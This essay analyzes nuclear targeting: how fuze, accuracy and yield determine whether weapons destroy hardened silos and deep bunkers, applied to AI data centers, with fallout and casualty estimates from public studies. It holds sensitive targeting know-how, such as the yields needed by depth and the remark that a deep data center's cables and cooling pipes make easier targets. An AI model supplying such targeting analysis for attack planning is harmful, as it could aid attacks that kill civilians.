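The latest large gain in the lethality of American warheads came from changing when they explode. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) describes a new fuze that the US Navy began receiving in 2009 for its roughly 100 kt W76 warhead.

The points at which a 100 kt explosion would destroy a given silo form a dome over it. A warhead that flies slightly long can pass through the dome and land outside it, where an explosion on the ground would not destroy the silo. The old fuze could not correct for this, but the new one measures the warhead's altitude 60 to 80 kilometers up, before the air has slowed it much. If the warhead is higher than planned, it will overshoot, so the fuze detonates it earlier, while it is still inside the dome. Planners also aim slightly beyond the silo, so that more misses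 are overshoots that the fuze can correct.

The missile's CEP is still about 100 meters, but Kristensen and colleagues calculate that the chance of destroying a 2,000 psi target rises from 83 to 99 percent. Against a 10,000 psi target, the chance reaches 86 percent, about what three warheads with the old fuze would achieve together. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, Press rates the fuze as equivalent to a 40 percent improvement in accuracy. By the cube rule, that has the same effect as more than quadrupling the yield.

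The 10,000 psi figure is the US military's assumption about Russian silos, and it is hard to reconcile with Kataev's papers. According to Podvig, Soviet plans of 1985 called for raising every silo to 1,500 psi in the 1990s, and even that apparently never happened. Unless Russia has since hardened its silos far more than that, the new fuze is better than it needs to be. With this fuze, the Navy no longer needs its 455 kt W88 warheads for silos and can assign them to deep bunkers, where ground shock matters more than air blast.

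### Why the early warheads were so large

The largest warhead yields came before the hardest silos, which suggests that hard silos did not produce the multi-megaton warhead. The Titan II and the SS-9, which carried such warheads, entered service in the 1960s, and yields then fell while silos became stronger.

Poor accuracy explains the large early yields more than hard targets do. Hafemeister gives the accuracy of American missile guidance as about 5 miles in 1954 and a quarter of a mile in 1970. By his fuller blast formula, a 9 Mt explosion 5 miles away produces only about 5 psi, roughly what it takes to destroy a brick house. A missile that missed by that much needed a yield in the megatons even against a city. Guidance had improved by the time the Titan II was ready, but engineers had chosen rockets and warheads years earlier, when they could not be sure how accurate guidance would become.

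Early missile technology was another reason for large warheads. Until engineers learned to aim several warheads separately from one missile, a heavy rocket could deliver more destruction only by carrying a heavier bomb. Once they had, a country that wanted to threaten cities had no reason to keep a single large warhead, because ten smaller ones with the same total yield would wreck about twice the area.

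In the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union could deploy the SS-18 with either a single 20 Mt warhead or several smaller ones. Only the 20 Mt version had good odds of destroying a Minuteman silo. If the main purpose had been to destroy the 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the Soviet Union should have built hundreds of that version. It built about 30 and put multiple warheads on the other SS-18s, though these smaller warheads were inaccurate and nearly useless against silos.

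Podvig explains this by the force's purpose. After a fierce internal debate in the late 1960s, known as the "small civil war," Soviet leaders chose to build missiles that could survive an American attack and strike back. Only some of the missiles would survive, so it made sense for each to carry several warheads. The leaders chose among missile designs mainly to satisfy rival design bureaus and limit the cost of converting silos. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union also dropped a guided warhead that would have been far more accurate, an odd decision if its aim was to destroy silos. Podvig thinks political and ideological motives, which would include prestige, played a limited role at best.

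His evidence is stronger on capabilities than on motives. The test results and silo tables are records from the time, whereas he infers intentions largely from what the Soviet Union built and what it canceled. His subject is the modernization of the 1970s, so someone in the 1960s may still have wanted 20 Mt on the SS-9 for a few especially hard targets. There were only about 230 SS-9s in 1970, though, far too few to attack every Minuteman silo.

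Hard targets probably mattered more to the United States. Leitenberg concludes from declassified archives that American targeting plans had been essentially counterforce since the early 1950s. Hafemeister tries to measure the effect of hard targets on yield. A twentyfold improvement in accuracy would have let yields fall by a factor of 8,000 for the same mission, but they fell by a factor of about 100. He reasons that the rest of the gain in accuracy must have gone into overcoming hardened silos and raising the odds of success. This estimate is rough, partly because the smallest warheads in his comparison were on submarine missiles too inaccurate to attack silos.

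The same thing seems to have happened again since the 1980s. The best American missile had a CEP of 183 meters in the middle of that decade, and the average was down to 90 to 120 meters by 2010, according to Press. Counting improvements to the fuze as well, he estimates that a warhead with about one sixty-fourth of the old yield would now be as effective against a hard target. The United States has deployed some very small warheads, but its Minuteman missiles still carry warheads of around 300 kt. It used most of the improvement to raise the chance of destroying a target. By Press's figures, two Minuteman warheads had a 79 percent chance of destroying a 3,000 psi silo in 1985 and have a 96 percent chance today.

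Hardening raised the yield an attacker needed until accuracy improved enough to compensate. Over the whole period, hard silos seem to have slowed the fall in yields more than they caused the original rise.

### Margin for error

Attackers had good reason to keep more yield than the formula required. Bunn and Tsipis analyzed a Soviet attack on the Minuteman force with 550 kt warheads, assuming a CEP of about 250 meters. One such warhead must explode within roughly 300 meters of a 2,000 psi silo to destroy it, and has a 63 percent chance of doing so. Two warheads raise the chance to 86 percent, and figures like that alarmed Washington.

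That figure assumes that every missile works. If three in four work, the chance falls to 72 percent. It drops to 66 percent if the CEP in a real attack is 10 percent worse than in tests, or to 68 percent if the silos are 20 percent harder than expected. The first explosion also throws up dust and debris that can knock the second warhead off course or destroy it. If all the uncertainties go against the attacker, two warheads per silo destroy 45 percent of the force. Nobody could narrow the range much by experiment, because no silo had ever been through a nuclear explosion and the atmospheric tests had produced little data on pressures above 200 psi.

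Bunn and Tsipis were, if anything, too generous to the attacker. Podvig found that these missiles had a CEP of about 400 meters in Soviet tests. With that CEP and three in four missiles working, the same calculation gives about 44 percent, before accounting for any of the other problems.

A planner can respond to such doubts with better guidance or more yield. Bunn and Tsipis found that halving the CEP would bring the result back above 80 percent even under unfavorable conditions. They thought larger warheads would help little against 1,000 silos, because the Soviet Union had only about 100 missiles armed with a single large warhead, but would be more useful against a small number of especially valuable targets. If the United States put 100 of its new ten-warhead MX missiles in silos, the Soviet Union could fit its large-warhead missiles with better guidance and aim one at each silo, followed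 by a half-megaton warhead. That would destroy 77 percent of the silos under unfavorable assumptions.

A few hardened data centers holding most of a rival's compute would resemble the 100 MX silos more than the 1,000 Minuteman silos. They would be obvious targets for an attacker with a small stock of very large warheads, at least until the owner spread the chips over more sites.

### The 2,000 psi threshold

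Better accuracy lets an attacker use a smaller weapon, but it does not always let the weapon explode high enough to avoid local fallout. The fallout-free height is the lowest burst height at which almost no local fallout forms without rain. According to the National Research Council, a 100 kt weapon with a CEP of about 100 meters, detonated at this height, has a better than 95 percent chance of destroying a target of about 500 psi. For targets harder than about 2,000 psi, the weapon has to explode lower to be highly effective, whatever its yield or accuracy.

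More yield does not help when a bomb has to explode high enough to avoid drawing up soil. A larger bomb produces 2,000 psi at a greater distance, but its fireball is also larger, so it has to explode higher. The two effects roughly cancel, and the pressure on the ground directly below stays about the same. Even perfect accuracy cannot raise that pressure, because it can only put the explosion directly overhead.

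The older silo studies support this. Bunn and Tsipis note that when a half-megaton weapon explodes at the best height for attacking a 2,000 psi silo, its fireball touches the ground for several seconds and lifts thousands of tons of debris.

Press is more optimistic, writing that very high accuracy now allows attackers to destroy hard targets with air bursts that create little or no fallout, and that further improvement will make conventional weapons an option. Who is right depends largely on how hard the targets are. If Russian silos are still at 1,500 psi or less, as Kataev's papers suggest, they fall below the council's threshold and Press may well be right about them. If they are at 3,000 psi, as Press assumes in his own calculations, they are above it, and a clean air burst would not be highly effective.

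A surface burst can destroy harder targets, but it still needs either high yield or high accuracy. For silos of 1,000 to 5,000 psi, the National Research Council pairs 1 Mt with a CEP of about 100 meters and 250 kt with a CEP of a few tens of meters.

A data center built at the surface would probably be hardened to less than 2,000 psi, because that pressure puts about 1,400 metric tons on every square meter of roof. A silo lid spans only a few meters, but a gigawatt of AI racks covers about 30,000 square meters, and a single roof over them would have to carry about 42 million metric tons. An owner could build rows of narrow concrete vaults instead, but the cooling equipment and substations outside would still fail at pressures not much higher than those that destroy a house.

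If the chips sat in 500 psi vaults, an attacker with modern guidance would not need a larger weapon or a lower burst than it already had. An attacker with poor guidance would need a much larger weapon, as in the 1960s. Under Hafemeister's formula, a 90 percent chance of destroying a 500 psi structure requires about 30 kt at a CEP of 100 meters and about 30 Mt at a CEP of one kilometer.

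## Deep bunkers: where accuracy stops replacing yield

A silo's lid is at the surface, so a more accurate warhead can always explode closer to it. But if the target is a bunker 300 meters down, a warhead that lands exactly on its aim point is still almost 300 meters away when it explodes, even if it first digs a few meters into the ground.

### Ground shock

Air blast hardly reaches a structure at that depth. The danger is ground shock, a pulse of pressure that travels through the rock. The explosion crushes the nearest rock and drives it downward. The pulse weakens as it spreads and cracks rock along the way. When a strong pulse reaches a tunnel, the surrounding rock squeezes inward and the tunnel collapses. A weaker pulse may only knock slabs off the walls and roof.

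Analysts often state the strength of deep tunnels in kilobars. One kilobar is about 14,500 psi, seven times the pressure that a Minuteman silo could supposedly survive. The National Research Council used one kilobar as its standard hardness for deep targets. At about that stress, a modestly reinforced tunnel 10 to 20 meters wide in good granite has an even chance of collapsing.

Depth limits the value of accuracy. Suppose a weapon's shock is equally strong in every direction and can destroy a certain tunnel up to 250 meters away. If the tunnel is 50 meters deep, the weapon can miss by 245 meters and still destroy it. At 150 meters deep it can miss by 200 meters, and at 240 meters deep by only 70. At 260 meters, even a perfect hit fails. Accuracy therefore matters more as the tunnel's depth approaches 250 meters, and beyond that only a larger yield helps. The National Research Council found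 a similar pattern in more detailed calculations, with accuracy becoming more important down to about 150 meters and less important relative to yield beyond that.

For a tunnel 300 meters deep, a weapon that misses by 100 meters explodes 316 meters from it. The yield needed grows roughly as the cube of that distance, so perfect guidance would reduce the required yield by only about 15 percent. Against a silo, halving the CEP had the same effect as an eightfold increase in yield. Very poor guidance still matters, because a miss of 700 meters, the CEP of the first SS-18s, would put the explosion about 760 meters from the tunnel and require 16 times the yield needed directly above it.

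### What the 2005 study calculated

Congress had asked for an estimate of the harm that earth penetrators and other weapons would do to people nearby. To produce one, the National Research Council's committee also had to work out how large a weapon would be needed to destroy a buried target. It received classified and public briefings and used the government's computer models. One model simulated the shock traveling down through granite. Another, which US Strategic Command also uses, calculated the probability of severe damage from the weapon's yield and accuracy and the target's hardness.

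The committee assumed that the attacker knew the target's location and layout, and that the weapon got past the defenses, survived hitting the ground and exploded. Under these assumptions, which it called unrealistic, a 300 kt earth penetrator could destroy targets down to about 200 meters with high probability, and a 1 Mt penetrator down to about 300 meters. Many underground command complexes and missile tunnels lie between 100 and 400 meters deep, and most are less than 250 meters deep. A precise weapon of less than 10 kt could destroy targets as deep as 85 meters, so an attacker with good guidance does not need a high yield to destroy shallow targets.

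These figures depend on the weapon exploding underground. A surface burst releases most of its energy into the air, and the National Research Council estimates that it puts only about a fiftieth as much into ground shock as the same weapon exploded deep enough underground. Most of the improvement comes in the first few meters. At a depth of 3 meters, a 300 kt weapon produces as much ground shock as a surface burst with 15 to 25 times the yield, or roughly 6 Mt. At about 15 meters the factor would approach 50, but driving a weapon deeper makes it more likely to break up on the way.

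Other estimates of the benefit differ. The Congressional Research Service's *Bunker Busters* (2005) gives a factor of 20 to 50, a figure from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US warheads. Weapon size may explain part of the difference. A small weapon gets the full benefit at a shallower depth than a large one, and weapons scientists at Los Alamos calculated that 1 kt exploded 7 meters underground matches 50 kt at the surface.

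The limits of 200 and 300 meters also depend on how sure the attacker wants to be. The National Research Council estimates that a 300 kt penetrator with a CEP of 10 meters has an even chance of destroying a tunnel 350 to 400 meters deep, but a 95 percent chance only down to about 250 meters. By the cube rule, a 95 percent chance at a given depth takes roughly three to four times the yield that an even chance does. An attacker who can strike only once, or who cannot check the damage afterward, has a reason to use the larger yield.

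### Deeper than 300 meters

The required yield grows roughly as the cube of the depth. Going from 200 to 300 meters multiplies the depth by 1.5 and the required yield by about 3.3, from 300 kt to 1 Mt. The cube of 1.5 is about 3.4. A surface burst as effective as the 1 Mt penetrator would need 15 to 25 Mt.

The next table continues the calculation past 300 meters. The penetrator yields in the first two rows come from the council, and those below are extrapolations. The last column shows each penetrator yield multiplied by 15 to 25.

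| Depth | Earth penetrator | Surface burst |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.3 Mt | 4.5 to 7.5 Mt |
| 300 m | 1 Mt | 15 to 25 Mt |
| 400 m (extrapolated) | 2.4 Mt | 36 to 59 Mt |
| 500 m (extrapolated) | 4.6 Mt | 69 to 116 Mt |
| 700 m (extrapolated) | 13 Mt | 190 to 320 Mt |

The National Research Council reports that a few of the known buried facilities lie 500 or even 700 meters deep in solid granite or limestone. Without a penetrator, reliably destroying them would take a larger yield than that of any weapon ever built. The largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, had a yield of about 50 Mt.

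The extrapolated figures could be well off, even for the rock the council assumed. Its models treated the granite as uniform, but real rock has layers, joints and faults that can strengthen or weaken the shock. The council's own estimates of stress at depth are accurate only to within a factor of two. The figures in the penetrator column are probably too low for the deepest targets, because a larger weapon has to go deeper to get the same benefit. A 13 Mt weapon would have to penetrate about 10 meters into the rock to gain as much as a 300 kt weapon does at 3 meters.

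Predictions of tunnel damage are also weakly supported, because all the methods rest on eight underground nuclear tests. Only two of these, Hard Hat in 1962 and Pile Driver in 1966, were dedicated experiments on structures in granite. Most of the test tunnels suffered severe damage at 1 to 1.5 kilobars or less, but a few extremely strong ones in granite survived 3 to 4 kilobars. Every structure in an excavation 5 meters or more across collapsed.

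That last result is a problem for anyone putting a large data center underground. Racks can stand in narrow tunnels, but the 30,000 square meters of floor that a gigawatt needs would take 6 kilometers of tunnel 5 meters wide. The length would also help the owner if thick rock separated the tunnel's branches, because the network might then extend past the reach of one weapon. An attacker would then need a larger yield or several weapons to destroy all of it. The council treated each deep target as a single point.

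The cube rule suggests that two weapons detonated together at one spot would reach only about 26 percent deeper than one. If they were detonated one after the other, the first would blast away some of the cover but leave broken rock that could absorb more of the second shock. The table does not account for either effect.

### The command posts of the 1960s

In 1961 the United States began building a command center inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, under what is usually said to be about 600 meters of granite. By the same extrapolation, destroying a typical tunnel at that depth with high probability would take an 8 Mt penetrator or a surface burst of 120 to 200 Mt. The entrances and outside connections are much easier to hit.

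A year later the Pentagon was considering a far deeper site. The War Zone's *The Pentagon’s Plan To Build A Secret Super Command Bunker* describes the Deep Underground Command Center, a refuge for the president and senior advisers about 3,500 feet (1,070 meters) beneath Washington. Elevators and a small transit system would bring officials from their offices within 15 minutes, and the bunker would support them for at least 30 days. Planners wanted it to survive several surface bursts of 100 to 200 Mt each, or weapons of up to 100 Mt that penetrated 70 to 100 feet into the ground before exploding.

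In this case, fear of large weapons led to the proposal to dig deeper. The Soviet Union tested Tsar Bomba in October 1961, and the proposal reached Defense Secretary Robert McNamara the following January. In a 1963 draft memorandum, McNamara's office warned that six to ten 10 Mt weapons could probably eliminate the existing fixed command posts and their communications. The United States therefore decided that its bunkers weren't deep enough before the Soviet Union had deployed any weapon for attacking a bunker more than a kilometer down.

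The bunker's two design requirements are hard to reconcile with the later physics. A 100 Mt weapon that penetrated 70 to 100 feet would produce roughly 20 times as much ground shock as it would at the surface, if the council's figures hold at that size. Yet the planners expected the bunker to survive both kinds of attack at similar yields. By the cube rule, a penetrator of about 45 Mt would very probably destroy an ordinary deep tunnel at that depth. The planners may have expected their structure to be much stronger, but a 1975 review for the Pentagon noted that its hardness figures came from theoretical calculations that some people considered speculative.

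McNamara nevertheless recommended the project, according to *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 15* (1963). A briefing reproduced in *Documents from The LBJ Library and Museum, Austin, TX* records that in December he approved planning for a small version that would house about 50 people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended against funding it. They considered it too small and its communications too uncertain for a military command center, and they doubted that its occupants could get out after a large attack on Washington.

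Congress refused the money in the next budget, and President Lyndon Johnson had dropped the project by the end of 1965. Keeny, then a White House adviser, later recalled Johnson saying he had no intention of hiding in an expensive hole while Washington burned, though The War Zone says the story may be apocryphal. Nobody built the bunker, so it is unknown how the Soviet Union would have responded to it.

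### From the B53 to the B61-13

The clearest case of bunkers affecting yield is the American B53 bomb, which entered service in 1962 with a yield of about 9 Mt. On the figures above, a 9 Mt surface burst could destroy targets down to somewhere between 210 and 250 meters, which would cover most of the known command complexes. The United States relied on the B53 for the deepest targets and kept it into the 1990s, long after retiring the Titan II missile, whose warhead had a similar yield. Deep bunkers gave the United States a reason to keep the bomb but probably did not lead it to build the bomb, since both superpowers were building multi-megaton weapons for other reasons in those years.

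The B53 still fell short of modern safety standards after a modification in 1988. According to the National Research Council, the United States replaced it with the B61-11, which the Pentagon authorized in September 1995. Engineers put the nuclear components of an existing bomb, the B61-7, in a strong steel case left over from a canceled penetrator, and had finished the main work by the end of 1996. The unchanged nuclear and electrical parts limited how hard an impact the bomb could survive, and the penetration tests used hard soil and frozen soil.

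Outside analysts usually put the B61-11's yield at about 400 kt. If they are right, it had about one twenty-second of the yield of the B53 it replaced, a reduction within the range that penetration can offset. The United States kept roughly the same ability to destroy bunkers with a much smaller explosion, at least in ground that the new bomb could enter. The ground still would not contain the fallout, because containing even a 300 kt explosion would take a carefully sealed hole about 800 meters deep.

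Deeper targets brought back the demand for higher yields. In May 2003 the government began an engineering study of the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, which would put either the B61 or the larger B83 in a heavier case. It was meant to threaten many more targets than the B61-11 could, although the instructions did not allow changing the original bomb's yield. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Earth-Penetrating Weapons* gives the planned weapon's yield as 1.2 Mt, which by the cube rule would reach about 320 meters. The National Research Council reports that more than 100 of the roughly 10,000 hard and deeply buried targets could be candidates for such a weapon.

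Supporters argued that enemies might doubt a president would use a Cold War bomb with an enormous yield, and that a penetrator could destroy the same target with a smaller one. The Congressional Research Service sets out the objections. Both candidate bombs still had substantial yields, so a president might be just as reluctant to use them. Bunker owners could respond by digging deeper, dispersing their weapons or moving their leaders. Senator Dianne Feinstein and other critics also said the project would undermine American efforts to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. *Earth Penetrating Nuclear Warheads against Deep Targets* (Oelrich, Purnell and Drewes, 2005) called nuclear attacks on underground targets "conceptually unsound."

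Political opposition kept the United States from building the more powerful weapon that the physics favored. Congress removed the project's funding for fiscal year 2005. David Hobson, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee responsible for the money, thought the United States could not credibly oppose the spread of nuclear weapons while pursuing new uses for its own. The administration asked for funding again the next year but withdrew the request in October 2005, and later work emphasized conventional penetrators.

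The Pentagon announced the B61-13, the newest American nuclear bomb, in October 2023 as an additional option against harder targets and large military areas, and the first one was complete by May 2025. Its yield is similar to that of the older B61-7, which outside analysts put at about 360 kt, but its guided tail makes it more accurate. This accuracy should help considerably against shallow and moderately deep bunkers. It can't make up for the limited yield against bunkers deeper than about 250 meters, so the B61-13 does not fill the role planned for the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator.

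### What depth costs each side

Doubling the depth of a tunnel means an attacker needs about eight times the yield. The owner's costs rise far less than eightfold because the main change is longer shafts, though deep rock can bring water, heat and construction problems.

Strengthening a tunnel protects it less than digging deeper does. In the National Research Council's calculations, a 300 kt penetrator can destroy a target hardened to 0.25 kilobar at a depth of 501 meters and one hardened to 1 kilobar at 389 meters. Making the tunnel four times as strong therefore only about doubles the yield an attacker needs, and digging about 30 percent deeper gives the same protection.

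The Washington bunker gives some idea of what it costs to build very deep. Its larger version would have had 100,000 square feet and cost $310 million, or about $2.6 billion in 2020 dollars. That comes to $26,000 per square foot, 13 times Hall's price for an underground data center. At that rate, floor space for a gigawatt of AI racks would cost over $8 billion, more than a quarter of the price of the first 1 GW phase in the UAE. The smaller version was far more expensive per square foot, which suggests that much of the cost came from reaching that depth. A big data center could spread that cost over more chips.

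Early estimates of this kind deserve some suspicion. The Air Force's Strategic Air Command planned a similar bunker at the same depth, but its estimated cost doubled and its opening date slipped from 1965 to 1969. By the end of 1963 the command had given up on the bunker and moved its emergency command posts onto aircraft, which wouldn't be possible for a gigawatt data center.

Depth also makes the heat problem worse. Rock typically warms by about 25 degrees C per kilometer of depth, so the walls of a very deep hall offer even less natural cooling. Removing a gigawatt of heat with water that warms by 30 degrees would require a flow of about eight cubic meters per second. A water column a kilometer high adds about 100 atmospheres of pressure at the bottom, so the owner would need heavy pipes or several separate cooling loops. The Army Corps of Engineers designed another deep command center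 in the late 1970s, with more than 3 miles of air tunnels and separate structures for power, fuel and water. The Pentagon canceled that project in 1979.

The attacker's bombers and missiles limit how large a weapon it can carry. Tsar Bomba weighed about 27 metric tons and needed a specially modified bomber. The United States considered weapons of 50 to 100 Mt for about a decade. Kaysen, in *Memorandum from Kaysen to President Kennedy, May 20* (1963), reported that the Defense Department wanted to develop them for the B-52, which could have had them by about 1967. The Atomic Energy Commission was unenthusiastic, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended against developing a high-yield warhead for existing missiles at that time. The Defense Department also came to oppose development for the time being, though Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security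 Affairs (Bundy)*, supported being ready to test such weapons if the test ban collapsed.

Penetrators need less yield, which saves weight, but they also need a strong, heavy case. The National Research Council considered a penetrating bomb of about 2.7 metric tons, which only an aircraft could deliver. Missiles can carry lighter penetrators, and in the 1980s the United States finished designing one for the Pershing II before shelving it. Air defenses are common, whereas missile defenses hardly existed in 2005. An attacker that needs a heavy bomb may therefore have to deliver it by aircraft, which the bunker's owner is better able to stop.

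The pressure toward higher yields is greatest for targets between about 100 and 400 meters deep. Accurate weapons of modest yield are enough for shallower targets. For deeper ones, a surface burst would need more energy than Tsar Bomba released, and even a penetrator would need several megatons and a case able to survive the impact. A country could probably build such a weapon, but the bunker's owner could defeat it by digging another 100 or 200 meters. An attacker would therefore have good reason to target the cables and cooling pipes instead, since these have to reach the surface however deep the chips are.

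## Low bursts and fallout: what the change means for people

To destroy very hard and deeply buried targets, an attacker has to explode a weapon close to the ground or a few meters into it, where soil enters the fireball. For people living downwind, this can matter more than the size of the bomb, because the soil comes back down as radioactive fallout.

### How soil becomes fallout

A nuclear weapon gets much of its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, and the fragments are intensely radioactive. They start out as hot gas in the fireball. In a high air burst they have little else to mix with, so they condense into particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across or smaller. Particles this small drift for so long that most of their radioactivity decays before they reach the ground.

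A low burst adds soil to the radioactive cloud. The National Research Council divides what follows into three phases. In about the first 20 seconds, material from the crater and dust kicked up by the blast mix with the fission products. Over the next ten minutes, the cloud rises and cools, and the fission products condense onto the grains of soil. The wind then carries the cloud for up to two days while the grains drop out of it. Marble-sized pieces land near the crater, while grains the size of fine sand can travel a few hundred miles and mostly land within a day.

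A 1 Mt surface burst lifts about 300,000 tons of soil, in a cloud whose top reaches about 20 kilometers. A low air burst of the same yield lifts about a third as much. Above roughly 70 meters, a 1 Mt explosion no longer digs a crater, but its winds still raise dust. The fallout-free height is much greater, at approximately

H = 55 m × Y^0.4

where Y is the yield in kilotons. That gives about 350 meters for 100 kt and 870 meters for 1 Mt. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki exploded about 500 meters up, roughly three times the fallout-free height for their yields, and the council reports no injuries from fallout in either city.

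At the other extreme, the American Bravo test of 1954 was a 15 Mt explosion at the surface of Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its fallout substantially contaminated more than 7,000 square miles (18,000 square kilometers), extending over 350 miles downwind, and took about ten hours to start landing at the far edges.

### What sets the dose

The amount of radioactive material depends on the fission yield, the part of the energy that comes from splitting atoms rather than fusing them. Modelers often assume that fission supplies half of the total. In *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, a study of China's new missile silos, Philippe and Stepanov (2023) assumed 300 kt warheads with a fission yield of 150 kt each. They noted that the true fission yield could be 0.3 to 2.4 times that.

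Fallout loses its strength quickly. Modelers commonly use the rule

R = R₁ × t^(−1.2)

where R₁ is the dose rate one hour after the explosion and R the rate after t hours. Each sevenfold increase in time cuts the rate about tenfold. If fallout arrives after one hour, a person who stays in the same place receives about two-thirds of the two-week dose by the end of the first day.

Early shelter therefore helps a great deal. *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel, 1986) gives protection factors, which are how many times a building reduces the outdoor dose. The factor is about 2.5 for a wooden house, 5 for a brick house and 10 to 20 for a basement. Doses are in grays (Gy), a measure of the radiation energy the body absorbs, and around 4 Gy kills about half of those exposed to it. If the outdoor dose is 20 Gy, someone in a wooden house receives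 8 Gy and will probably die, while someone in a basement receives 1 to 2 Gy and will probably live.

People eventually have to leave shelter. Daugherty and colleagues calculate that someone who spends two days behind a perfect shield and then goes outside for two hours a day has an overall protection factor of only about 20. They also doubt that hungry, cold or injured survivors could withstand as much radiation as official estimates assumed, and their calculations include lethal doses as low as 2.5 Gy.

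Who needs shelter from fallout depends on the wind. In Philippe and Stepanov's model, about 80 percent of the radioactivity from a 300 kt surface burst starts out between 8 and 15 kilometers up, where the jet stream can blow at 40 to 60 meters per second. At those speeds, the cloud travels 700 kilometers in three to five hours.

Rain can bring radioactive particles down in concentrated patches far from the explosion, even after an air burst above the fallout-free height. After a Nevada test in April 1953, heavier fallout landed around Troy, New York, on the other side of the country. Fallout from the first atomic test, in New Mexico in 1945, reached Indiana and was discovered only after contaminated packing straw spoiled X-ray film.

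### Why a penetrator is no cleaner

An earth penetrator that explodes a few meters underground releases its fallout into the air. The explosion creates a bubble of hot gas in the rock and sends a shock wave to the surface, where the top layers break away and fly upward. The bubble expands toward this weakened ground, bursts through it and carries the fission products out with the rock. Gas can also escape through the hole the weapon made as it entered the ground.

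Containing even a 1 kt explosion requires a carefully sealed hole about 70 meters deep, but the National Research Council puts the greatest depth a penetrator can reach in medium-strength rock at about 7 meters. Linton Brooks, then head of the agency responsible for US warheads, apologized to Congress in March 2005 for any suggestion that a bomb could go deep enough to trap all its fallout. *Projected Casualties Among U.S. Military Personnel and Civilian Populations* (Wilk, Stanlick and colleagues, 2005) quotes him as saying, "I don't believe the laws of physics will ever let that be true."

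The council concluded that, for practical purposes, a penetrator causes as many casualties as a surface burst of the same yield. Wilk and colleagues, writing for Physicians for Social Responsibility, which campaigns against the weapon, say a penetrator would produce more fallout than a surface burst. Past tests can't settle the question, because only three American underground tests were shallow enough to be a useful guide, and none was in rock.

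A penetrator saves lives only because it lets the attacker use a lower yield. In the deep-bunker calculations, it needed about 1/15 to 1/25 the yield of a surface burst to destroy the same tunnel.

### Casualties around a single bunker

The National Research Council had the Defense Threat Reduction Agency estimate casualties, meaning deaths and serious injuries, for attacks on three imaginary bunkers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, estimated deaths for selected cases. Target A was 3 kilometers from the center of a city of 3 million people. Target B had a small town 13 kilometers away but no city closer than 60 kilometers. Target C also had a small town nearby, at a distance of 20 kilometers. The calculations included a year's worth of winds but no rain.

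| | Target A (city) | Target B (remote) | Target C (remote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on casualties of ten times the yield | about 2 times as many | 6 to 10 times as many | 6 to 10 times as many |
| Casualties from a surface burst, compared with a penetrator of 1/25 the yield | 2 to 7 times as many | 10 to 30 times as many | 15 to 60 times as many |

At Target A, even a small weapon reaches many people, so a larger one increases the number proportionally less than at the remote sites. At those sites, blast from a small weapon reaches almost nobody, but a larger weapon spreads lethal fallout as far as the towns. For penetrators below 300 kt, fallout caused more casualties than blast, heat and initial radiation combined.

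The council calculated that a penetrator used in or near a city would cause from thousands to more than a million casualties, depending mainly on yield. In remote areas, casualties would range from hundreds at low yields to hundreds of thousands at high yields with unfavorable winds. Overall, the council found that a penetrator used in a city would cause 2 to 10 times fewer casualties than a surface burst with 25 times the yield.

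In one example that used a map of Washington and assumed everyone was outdoors, a 10-kiloton penetrator would cause about 100,000 casualties. A 250-kiloton surface burst, which would have the same effect on a buried target, would cause about 800,000. Fallout accounted for about 75 percent of the casualties from the smaller weapon and about 60 percent from the larger one.

Wind direction can affect the number of deaths as much as the choice of weapon. A 300 kt penetrator on Target B killed about 15,000 people with the wind in one direction and 800,000 with it in another. With a bad wind, a 10 kt penetrator on Target B killed as many people as a 250 kt surface burst did with a good one. Wind mattered less for Target A, where a 300 kt penetrator killed between 1 million and 2 million people whatever the wind direction, because so many died from the explosion itself.

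An attacker could wait for a favorable wind forecast, and the National Research Council notes that American military guidance is to attack in ways that minimize harm to civilians. But the council found that forecasts of wind direction are typically off by 30 to 50 degrees. At Target B, an error of 20 degrees could change the number of casualties more than twentyfold.

Staying indoors reduced casualties by a factor of 2 to 8 in most cases. Later cancer deaths would raise the death toll by less than 20 percent at Target A but would about double it at Target B. These figures leave out contaminated food, especially milk. Cows gather radioactive iodine from a wide area of grass, and it concentrates in the thyroid glands of children who drink the milk. People who know about the danger can largely avoid it by throwing the milk away.

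The council considers its casualty estimates uncertain by about a factor of ten overall, and possibly more for remote targets. For targets outside cities, wind alone can change the number of fallout deaths by a factor of more than 100. Two computer programs agreed to within 10 to 30 percent, but their developers had calibrated both against the same measurements, mostly from ten above-ground tests, so the agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would otherwise be.

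### Attacks on whole silo fields

Casualty estimates for attacks on silo fields depend heavily on the assumed height of the burst. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told senators that a limited attack on military targets might cause 15,000 to 25,000 casualties. He later returned with a Pentagon calculation of about 800,000 deaths from an attack with a 1 Mt warhead on each of 1,054 American silos. Drell says in *Limited Nuclear War* that this calculation assumed extensive civil defense.

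An expert panel pointed out that an attacker trying to destroy the missiles would use ground bursts. It also doubted the Pentagon's assumption that city dwellers would know where to find shelters stocked for 30 days. Pentagon analysts then modeled an air burst and a ground burst of 550 kt on each silo, with less optimistic sheltering, and estimated 5.6 million deaths. The total yield was almost the same as before. Lower bursts and poorer shelter together raised the estimate sevenfold, though the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

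Four years later, *The Effects of Nuclear War* compared attacks on silos alone with attacks that also hit bomber and submarine bases. The choice of targets mattered no more than the size of the weapons, the share of surface bursts or the weather. Government estimates reviewed in the study put deaths from an attack on American silos alone at 1 to 3 percent of the population, or roughly 2 million to 7 million people at the time. Deaths from the broader attacks might reach 20 million, according to the study.

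Daugherty and colleagues modeled an attack on 1,215 American nuclear targets with almost 3,000 warheads totaling about 1,340 Mt. Two half-megaton warheads hit each silo and launch center, the first in a low air burst and the second on the ground. They estimated that the whole attack would kill 13 million to 34 million people, depending on the winds, the spread of fires and people's sensitivity to radiation. For the silos alone, using the Pentagon's assumptions about radiation, they estimated 4.9 million deaths, close to the Pentagon's revised figure.
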